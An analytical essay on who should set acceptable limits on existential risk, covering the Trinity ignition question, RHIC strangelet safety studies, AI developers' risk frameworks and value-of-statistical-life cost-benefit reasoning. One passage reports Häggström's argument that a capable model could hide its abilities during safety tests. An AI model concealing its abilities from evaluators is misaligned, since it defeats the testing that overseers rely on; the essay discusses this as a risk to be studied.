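A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two ways an AI could handle risk for its principals. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, so a cautious traveler's AI would get her to the airport three hours early. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool choose or tightly constrain its attitude. Users might choose among several such tools, as employees choose among retirement funds. Many arrangements fall between these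 two, such as an AI that copies its user's attitude but refuses to act recklessly.

A protective AI could be a proxy agent for some decisions. If it advised patients on whether to try an experimental drug, it could be bold with one and cautious with another, because each patient would bear her own risk. It couldn't adjust to each person when deciding whether the virus laboratory may open, because everyone lives with the same existential risk. A level that suits a cautious person also binds her bolder neighbor. People's attitudes to risk do differ. In experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56 and 81 percent of participants were risk averse, 13 to 29 percent were risk neutral, and 6 to 15 percent sought risk.

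The AI would also struggle to learn each person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices between hypothetical gambles poorly predict what those people actually do, so the researchers prefer to rely on real behavior or on people's general descriptions of themselves. But nobody has a history of real choices about human extinction. A woman who buys lottery tickets and insures her house has shown something about her attitude to financial risk, but very little about how much risk she would accept for humanity.

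The AI could combine the eight billion attitudes to risk, perhaps by averaging them, or it could adopt the most cautious reasonable one, as Buchak recommends when choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a cautious default deprives people of gains they would have wanted. In the laboratory's case, those people would include the patients waiting for a cure. Whichever rule the AI used, someone would have to choose it for everybody, and that person would be in the designer's position, not the user's.

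The off-the-shelf tool is the closer fit for a protective AI, but only in its most extreme form, in which developers give a single system one fixed attitude to risk. Such a system would lack most of what makes off-the-shelf tools acceptable. An employee can check a retirement fund's past returns and move her money if she dislikes them. People under a protective AI, like those under Bostrom's singleton, would have no alternative to switch to. Its track record would also be little help, because people could read it only if humanity had not gone extinct.

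On a smaller scale, Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly worry that the public may lose control of how much risk it bears if a few companies' systems take over decisions that millions of people used to make. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they may have no comparable power over an AI.

On existential risk, at least, a protective AI therefore has to act for whoever is responsible for the whole system. This doesn't make the AI risk neutral, because even the designer faces a single shared gamble on this question. Nor does it give developers the right to set the level of risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' own attitudes to risk should count, partly because developers can face lawsuits and lose customers when their systems cause harm. That reason doesn't apply here, because no courts or customers would be left if a protective AI allowed too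 much existential risk and the worst happened.

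## When those who create a risk set its limit

Developers may have no right to decide how much existential risk everyone else bears, but people in their position usually decide anyway. Physicists have had to ask more than once whether an experiment could destroy the world. Mostly, people inside the project or picked by its managers answered the question and judged that their answer was good enough. AI companies now do much the same. If the virus laboratory followed their example, its own director would decide what chance of a civilization-ending pandemic is acceptable.

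### The first atomic bomb

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if the explosion started a reaction that heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might burn through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

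Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the argument in a classified report, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries it away. Radiation escapes because the atmosphere is transparent to the x-rays that hot electrons give off. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in one version of the calculation the three assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. The loss was still larger at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor," and it shrank as the temperature rose.

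They finished the report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico, and ended it by calling further work "highly desirable." Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, writes as though the project had this warning before the test and went ahead anyway, which gets the order wrong. But the evidence in July 1945 was no better. Wiescher and Langanke write that without data on the reaction, ignition "could not be deemed impossible." Bethe, however, told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test that ignition would not happen. Physicists at Oak Ridge settled the matter in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose.

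The figure of three in a million appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) says that Compton reportedly would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That may have looked tolerable during a war that was killing thousands of people a day, but that figure excludes everyone who would have been born later.

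There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe insisted that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent points out that the 1946 analysis contains no probability and no way to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and a colleague relayed Bethe's view that Compton had made it up. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with the world.

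If so, Compton apparently thought a three in a million chance of ending the world was about the most he could accept, and the number is little evidence of the bomb's actual risk. Even that limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. Nautilus, a science magazine, quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind, which, taken literally, sets the limit at zero.

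In Germany, the question of whether a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire reached the head of government. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes a recollection that Hitler "was plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a planet that might become a glowing star.

### The collider on Long Island

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A published comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek drew attention to strangelets, hypothetical particles that contain a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. According to theory, a strangelet would probably have a positive charge and would therefore repel other nuclei and do no harm. But a stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei and grow, possibly until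 it had absorbed the Earth.

Two groups of physicists looked for evidence in nature that RHIC was safe. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years at energies as high as the collider's without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. Any strangelet that a cosmic ray produced on the Moon would be moving so fast that it might break apart in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

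They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovas. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had raised the supernova rate by half. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that each gold collision at RHIC had less than a one in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years.

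They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." This is a mistake. At 2 in a billion per year, one dangerous strangelet would be expected in 500 million years, so their bound allows a 63 percent chance that the Earth would be destroyed by then.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, commissioned the other study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues. Wilczek was one of its four authors. They argued mainly from theory that a negatively charged strangelet was implausible and that producing one at RHIC was even less plausible. They also worked out how strong the Moon's survival is as evidence of safety, and found that this depends heavily on which natural collisions count as a fair comparison.

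| Evidence | Highest risk it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, main bound of Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, heavier nuclei at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavier nuclei at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | up to 6 billion |

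Jaffe and colleagues considered the first row the most relevant. They also found a gap in the argument from stars, because a strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second could do its damage in a laboratory but would decay in space long before it reached a star.

### Kent's objection

The last column of the table follows the method of Kent, a Cambridge physicist, who multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. He argued that no government would let the collider run if a radiation hazard there were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. On the usual assumption that society should be averse to risk, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd," according to a New Scientist article that Kent cites.

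The physicists had a better reply. A bound is the most the risk could be, not an estimate of it, and if the accepted theory is right, the risk was zero. Jaffe and colleagues warned that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions." Kent grants that the true risk may be zero. He disputes the claim that the astronomical evidence was enough by itself, but takes no position on whether the theoretical case was. He argues that anyone who offers a ceiling as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead if the risk were that high, and he thinks few people would be.

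He then asked what limit would be consistent with existing policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste sites set a target of keeping the risk to the most exposed group below one in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident at such a site would kill about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so the matching limit is a billion times lower, about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. The bound from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher than this limit. If future people count too, extinction would mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, assuming that ten billion people live at any time for the next billion years, each for a century. That lowers the limit by another factor of ten million, to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year. Kent wanted the actual risk to be well below these figures.

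Kent's derivation is shakier than the arithmetic because it treats the guideline as a cap on the expected number of deaths. The guideline could equally be a promise to each person living near the site that their own risk will stay below one in a million. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk that it happens. Giving the same promise to everyone on Earth would therefore allow an extinction risk of one in a million per year, a billion times higher than Kent's limit.

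Kent answers several other objections himself. One is that he ignores the benefits of research, which might include an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives. He partly agrees, but replies that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the public had heard that it was negligible. Another objection is that limits this low would stop much else besides colliders. Kent suspects that people give up too easily, since more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds on the risk a great deal.

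People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, also discussed an "asteroid test," which permits an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid. Kent puts the natural risk at around one in a billion per year, so the main bound from Dar and colleagues narrowly fails the test. He also rejects the reasoning behind the test, arguing that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse those deaths by pointing out that nature kills far more.

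The order of events may matter more than any of these numbers. In the first version of their paper, Busza, Jaffe and the others wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." A risk of that size would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, they improved the calculation by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring phrases and stated that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Nobody else set a limit before the collider ran. Before these changes, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

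### AI developers

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant," the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The name honors Compton, whose own figure may have been invented. Even if companies calculate the constant, someone must still decide how high it may be.

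The law mostly lets AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute describes such a risk mainly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. None of the three sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

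Company frameworks generally don't either; they describe what a system can do. Häggström summarizes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), under which the company tested its models for dangerous ability in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human help. It rated each area from low to critical and gave the whole model the highest of the four ratings. The company's own rules then determined whether it could release the model. He describes the main rivals' frameworks as similar.

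Koessler and colleagues propose deriving limits on an AI's abilities from a limit on the probability of disaster. A company that starts with limits on abilities never has to say what chance of disaster it associates with a "high" rating, so two companies could use the same word and accept very different risks.

Some individuals have been more forthcoming. In 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter," the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2 percent. He argued that other dangers might destroy humanity anyway and that AI might prevent them. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths, and it is more than 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström points out that the number has to cover all of AI development.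 If each new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Where a public agency sets the limit

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicine and food production, where government agencies, rather than the companies themselves, commonly define the acceptable risk. The companies have to show that they meet it. American reactor operators, for instance, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. France is stricter about reactor failure. British inspectors rely less on numbers and more on the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard. Inspectors return after the license is granted, and a regulator can withdraw it.

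These limits aren't especially strict. A country with a hundred reactors, each just inside the American limit, should expect about one damaged core per century. The advantage of the limits is that they existed before the company asked for permission, and the company didn't choose them.

A public body isn't necessarily independent, though. The government ran the Manhattan Project and both funded and authorized the research at Brookhaven, and it wanted the results in both cases. Dar and colleagues, the three physicists who gave the second opinion on RHIC, all worked at CERN, which was building a collider to do similar experiments at about thirty times the energy. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have had repercussions for CERN. To their credit, Dar and colleagues reported that their argument was about 53,000 times weaker for CERN's collider.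 Over ten years, it would rule out only risks above roughly one in 1,000, and they recommended finding a better argument.

### Whether insiders should decide

Insiders know most about the danger. Teller first thought that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and a comment by Wilczek set off the alarm about strangelets. If Bethe is right, the physicists who did the calculations for Trinity were sure the atmosphere would not ignite, and the frightening estimate of the risk came from an administrator who hadn't read their work. A panel of outsiders might have spent years studying a danger that did not exist.

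But an agency can use developers' estimates of a risk without adopting their tolerance for it. Developers' knowledge is also limited. Häggström argues that they can't test a model in every situation it will meet, and that a capable enough model could hide its abilities during the tests. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it listed such concealment among the abilities it was studying but not yet testing for.

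Insiders can also decide quickly. A public inquiry in 1945 would have revealed the bomb to the enemy, and waiting for the Oak Ridge measurements would have delayed a decision until the 1950s. Ord (2022) cautions in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* against applying such lessons too directly today, because new technologies aren't weapons and the world isn't on the brink of total war. Even in wartime, speed was less necessary than it seems. Three years passed between Teller's question and the test, and an agency could have used that time to choose a limit in secret.

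Insiders would die with everyone else, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than a factory owner who lives upwind of the pollution. That is an argument for letting them set the limit, but they would also receive far more than an equal share of the gain. A scientist might accept a one in 10,000 chance of death for a discovery that would make her famous, while her neighbors would run the same risk and get only the enjoyment of reading about the discovery.

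The people on a project are not a fair sample of those who understand it. Suppose a hundred engineers agree that a new AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Ninety find that risk intolerable and refuse to work on the system. The remaining ten can then honestly and unanimously approve the project, and the company can report that its experts saw no reason to stop. Competition between projects makes this worse, because the group most willing to accept the risk acts first.

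Honest experts may also bring the wrong habits to the question. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a companion to his later paper, Kent observes that physicists ordinarily ignore a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being true. This is sensible when an error would waste a year, but even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when it would destroy the planet.

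Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes the experiment, doing the safety research well in advance, and including experts with no stake in the outcome. Regulated industries now do something close to this, but many started only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams only after several had failed in the 1970s. An agency for existential risk would have to get its limit right without learning from such a disaster first.

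A body that sets the limit would also need authority over everyone at risk. International bodies issue standards for nuclear safety, but national regulators set the numerical limits, which is reasonable when most of the harm from an accident stays near the reactor. A strangelet produced at Brookhaven, on Long Island, would have destroyed France as well, but French voters had no say in whether the laboratory could switch on its collider.

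## Pricing a reduction in risk with the value of a statistical life

Kent turned a tiny chance of extinction into a number of expected deaths. Government agencies often go further and put a price on expected deaths to compare with the cost of prevention. If a protective AI did the same, nobody would have to pick a tolerance level directly, because it would follow from what people will pay for safety and what safety costs.

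### Where the price comes from

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose work on high scaffolding adds one in 10,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death, and a construction company must pay at least an extra $1,000 a year to attract people to the job. Dividing $1,000 by one in 10,000 gives a VSL of $10 million. If 10,000 people take the job, the company pays them an extra $10 million a year in total and the added risk kills one of them a year on average, but no worker has agreed to certain death for $10 million.

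Wages also vary with skill and location, so economists use statistics to isolate the part that compensates for danger. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers also look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or ask them what they would pay to be safer. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. Wages are a good guide only if workers know the danger and could have taken a safer job. Surveys depend on people giving sensible answers about tiny probabilities.

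Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) reports that most fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption. Estimates based on soldiers' re-enlistment decisions were only $3 to $4 million, while those based on used-car prices and airbag rules were $9 to $11 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

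### When to stop

The VSL gives the AI a stopping rule, which is to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction costs more than the population times the VSL times the change in probability. For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, removing a one in a million risk of extinction is worth

340,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $3.4 billion,

or $10 per person.

Suppose the virus laboratory has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and its engineers propose three improvements.

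| Improvement | Risk removed | Value of removing it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better air filters | 5 in 10 million | $1.7 billion | $100 million |
| A second containment wall | 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $200 million |
| Moving to a remote island | 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $2 billion |

The AI would require the filters and the wall but not the move. That leaves a risk of 4 in 10 million, which is the tolerance level for this laboratory. If moving became cheap enough, the level would fall to 3 in 10 million, even if nobody's attitude to risk changed.

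The AI could also close the laboratory. Removing the remaining risk would be worth $1.36 billion, but closing the laboratory would also give up whatever the research would have achieved. If the research would save lives, the AI can compare those lives directly with the lives at risk. A risk of 4 in 10 million amounts to 136 expected American deaths, so the laboratory stays open if its research is expected to save more than 136 American lives. The size of the VSL matters only when the AI has to weigh lives against something else, such as money or convenience.

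Some officials distrust these prices. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone would prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency thought the old figures implied too much certainty. The agency will still estimate how much pollution each rule prevents. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Newsday that abandoning it would undermine the case for all health and safety rules. The figures are uncertain, but an agency that measures costs in dollars and benefits in tons of soot cannot tell when further cuts in pollution are no longer worth their cost.

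### What a 1 percent risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to extinction from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That amount covers protection for all of someone's remaining years, so people could spread the payment out. If the catastrophe would come within 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

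Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost almost 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. It is also much less than the VSL would suggest, since removing a 0.3 percent risk should be worth $30,000 per person and 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. Part of the gap may exist because staying at home could remove only some of the risk.

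The full model has one representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption and safety. Spending *x* on safety lowers the chance of extinction, *δ*(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*,

where *u* is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. This is the stopping rule with one refinement. Because of diminishing marginal utility, each further dollar hurts more as people have less left to live on.

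Jones's baseline case has a 1 percent risk over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk only to 0.75 percent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk, and the risk that remains is in effect a tolerance level. It works out at about one in 1,500 per year, nearly 700 times a limit of one in a million. Most of it is risk that no spending could remove, and the rest is too expensive to remove. If the initial risk of extinction were only 0.1 percent, with everything else the same, people who value their lives at $10 million each would do best to accept all of it and spend nothing. This is because safety is so expensive in the model, and nobody knows what it really costs.

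To allow for that uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Jones also varied the time until the catastrophe and the effectiveness of spending.

| Version of the model | Average best spending, share of GDP per year | Runs where at least 1% is best | Runs where zero is best |
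|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| A future population the size of today's also counts | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Only people alive today count, initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. The 65 percent in the first row depends on Jones's assumption that every value within each range is equally likely, so it isn't the probability that spending this much is right. Someone who thought safety research would probably achieve nothing would get many more zeros.

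### Who would pay

Jones doesn't say who should pay. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) thinks the natural reading is that each national government would pay on behalf of its own citizens. She doubts that governments would pay nearly as much as Jones recommends. People who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But if one country prevents extinction, every other country benefits, whether or not it helped pay.

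In practice, governments seem to spend much less on asteroid defense than the VSL would suggest. Chevalier estimates, very roughly, that American spending reduced the chance of a strike that would devastate the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a cost of about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that would match Jones's assumptions. Europe's spending is also far below the level its VSL would suggest, and other countries spend almost nothing. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense at all.

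Chevalier offers two explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may want more protection but find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on such small probabilities. If the first explanation is right, the stopping rule would make the AI more cautious than people want. If the second is right, it would give them the protection they would ask for if they understood the numbers. We can't tell from the spending figures alone which is right.

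AI may be a harder case than asteroids because countries can profit from developing it. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries might speed theirs up. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a similar position, since each expects the others to keep racing if it slows down. He suggests that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for safety research.

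A protective AI with authority over everyone could prevent such free riding. It would also put a higher price on reducing the risk, because it would count everyone. With eight billion people at $10 million each, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $80 billion instead of $3.4 billion, which easily justifies moving the laboratory to the island.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

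Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.

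Shulman and Thornley assume the package would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a value per statistical life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

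Nobody can measure the reduction in risk, so Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything known about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. With the more generous VSL and discount rate, 0.025 percentage points would be enough.

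They contrast this with an argument from longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's distant future. Many longtermists think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this belief would have to impose enormous costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilization. Voters wouldn't keep such a government in office. A policy based on citizens' own willingness to pay seldom costs them much more than is in their interest, and American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis.

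Shulman and Thornley also believe their policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as the longtermist one, because the best measures pass the ordinary cost-benefit test anyway and each measure makes the others less useful. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 percent chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. Their view is plausible, but they don't calculate how much risk would remain.

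Their argument transfers only partly to a protective AI. A machine with overwhelming power wouldn't need to win elections, so voters' opposition to a policy wouldn't stop it. They also think people have a moral reason to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that reason applies to the AI's designers too. But the package is meant for a world that spends very little on prevention. Showing that governments should do more is easier than showing where an AI should stop after it has taken all the cheap precautions.

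### From small risks to large ones

At $10 million each, 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 110 years of American GDP and more than anyone could pay. Martin and Pindyck stress that a VSL applies to small changes in risk and doesn't measure what a person or a country would pay to avoid certain death.

The philosopher and economist John Broome explains part of the problem in a lecture, *How to value a person's life* (Broome, 2022). Someone compensated for a risk of death can't spend the money if she dies, so the greater the risk, the less each dollar is worth to her and the more dollars she will demand. Near certain death, no amount may be enough. But Broome argues that the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability, so the payment she demands is not a consistent measure of how bad the risk is.

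This hardly matters for a risk of one in a million, since a person facing it will almost certainly live to spend her money. It matters more for Jones's 1 percent risk, which is about a hundred times larger than the risks in typical VSL studies. Jones's model accounts for the fact that large payments hurt more. A rough version of his calculation that ignores both this and the falling returns to safety spending gives 40 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent.

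Multiplying by the population is harder to defend. The scaffolding worker's wage shows what she would accept for a risk of dying while her family and everyone else lived on, not how much she cares whether humanity survives. Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume that the cost of extinction equals the sum of the costs of the individual deaths.

Martin and Pindyck price mass deaths more carefully by converting each death into an equivalent loss of consumption. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, a death is as bad as an 87.5 percent cut in a living person's consumption. A pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population, roughly as deadly as the 1918 flu, is then as bad as a 26 percent cut for everyone. They estimate that people should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption permanently to avoid future pandemics.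 But the same formula makes extinction equivalent to an 87.5 percent cut for everyone, with nothing added for the fact that nobody is left.

### People who pay less or cannot pay

Richer people will pay more for safety, so their VSL is higher. Studies that Martin and Pindyck cite find that the VSL rises about 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. At that rate, someone with a tenth of an American's income would have between a quarter and a third of the American's VSL.

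Everyone shares the risk of extinction, so the AI couldn't shift it onto the poor, but it could still undervalue what they would gain from a laboratory. Suppose two laboratories pose the same risk of extinction. One would cure a disease that kills people in rich countries, and the other would cure a disease that kills just as many people in poor countries. An AI that used each victim's own value of a statistical life might allow the first laboratory and close the second.

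A protective AI could avoid valuing poor people's lives less by using a single average VSL for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does across the United States. Broome proposes a more thorough fix. A poor person offers less for a reduction in risk because each dollar matters more to her, not because her life is worth less. Broome would therefore ask people what they would pay for a little more life of a given kind, then adjust the value of money so that an equally good stretch of life counts the same for everyone. A crude version would give every year of healthy life the same value. He would also count years instead of lives, since a treatment that gives someone a few more weeks does less good than one that gives her decades.

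People who don't exist yet can't pay anything, but Jones can include them by adding their welfare to the model. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the best level of spending in the baseline case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. But the person running the model has to choose how many future people to count, and a very large number could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

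Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. This approach respects the wishes of people alive today, but it counts future people only as much as people today care about them. If nobody cared, the refuges would get little funding, because they would be valued only for saving present lives and most people alive today would never get into one.

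The VSL also leaves out existential catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as a permanent tyranny whose subjects live to a healthy old age.

### Catastrophes compete for the same money

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis judges each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can go wrong when the projects are large. In their main model, disasters make people poorer. Each disaster that society pays to prevent also leaves it with less to live on, so paying to prevent the next one hurts more.

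In one of their examples, society faces three disasters. It would give up half its consumption to prevent the first, which would cost only a third. It would give up 37.5 percent to prevent either of the others, each of which would cost 20 percent. All three look worthwhile, and the first is the best single choice. To compare combinations, Martin and Pindyck convert each benefit and cost into utility, writing *B* for the benefit and *K* for the cost. They then look for the combination with the highest value of

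(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the first disaster has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and each of the others has *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25.

| Disasters prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

The best policy is to let the first disaster happen, even though society should prevent that one if it could prevent only one. Many small projects can cause the same problem. If people would pay 2 percent of consumption to remove each of many identical hazards, and removing each would cost 1.5 percent, they should remove only about 17.

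Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers, including a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 2, the best policy prevents five of them but not earthquakes or the climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, it prevents the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Many of the inputs are guesses, so these results aren't recommendations. But two governments that agreed on every probability and cost could still choose to prevent different disasters if their risk aversion differed.

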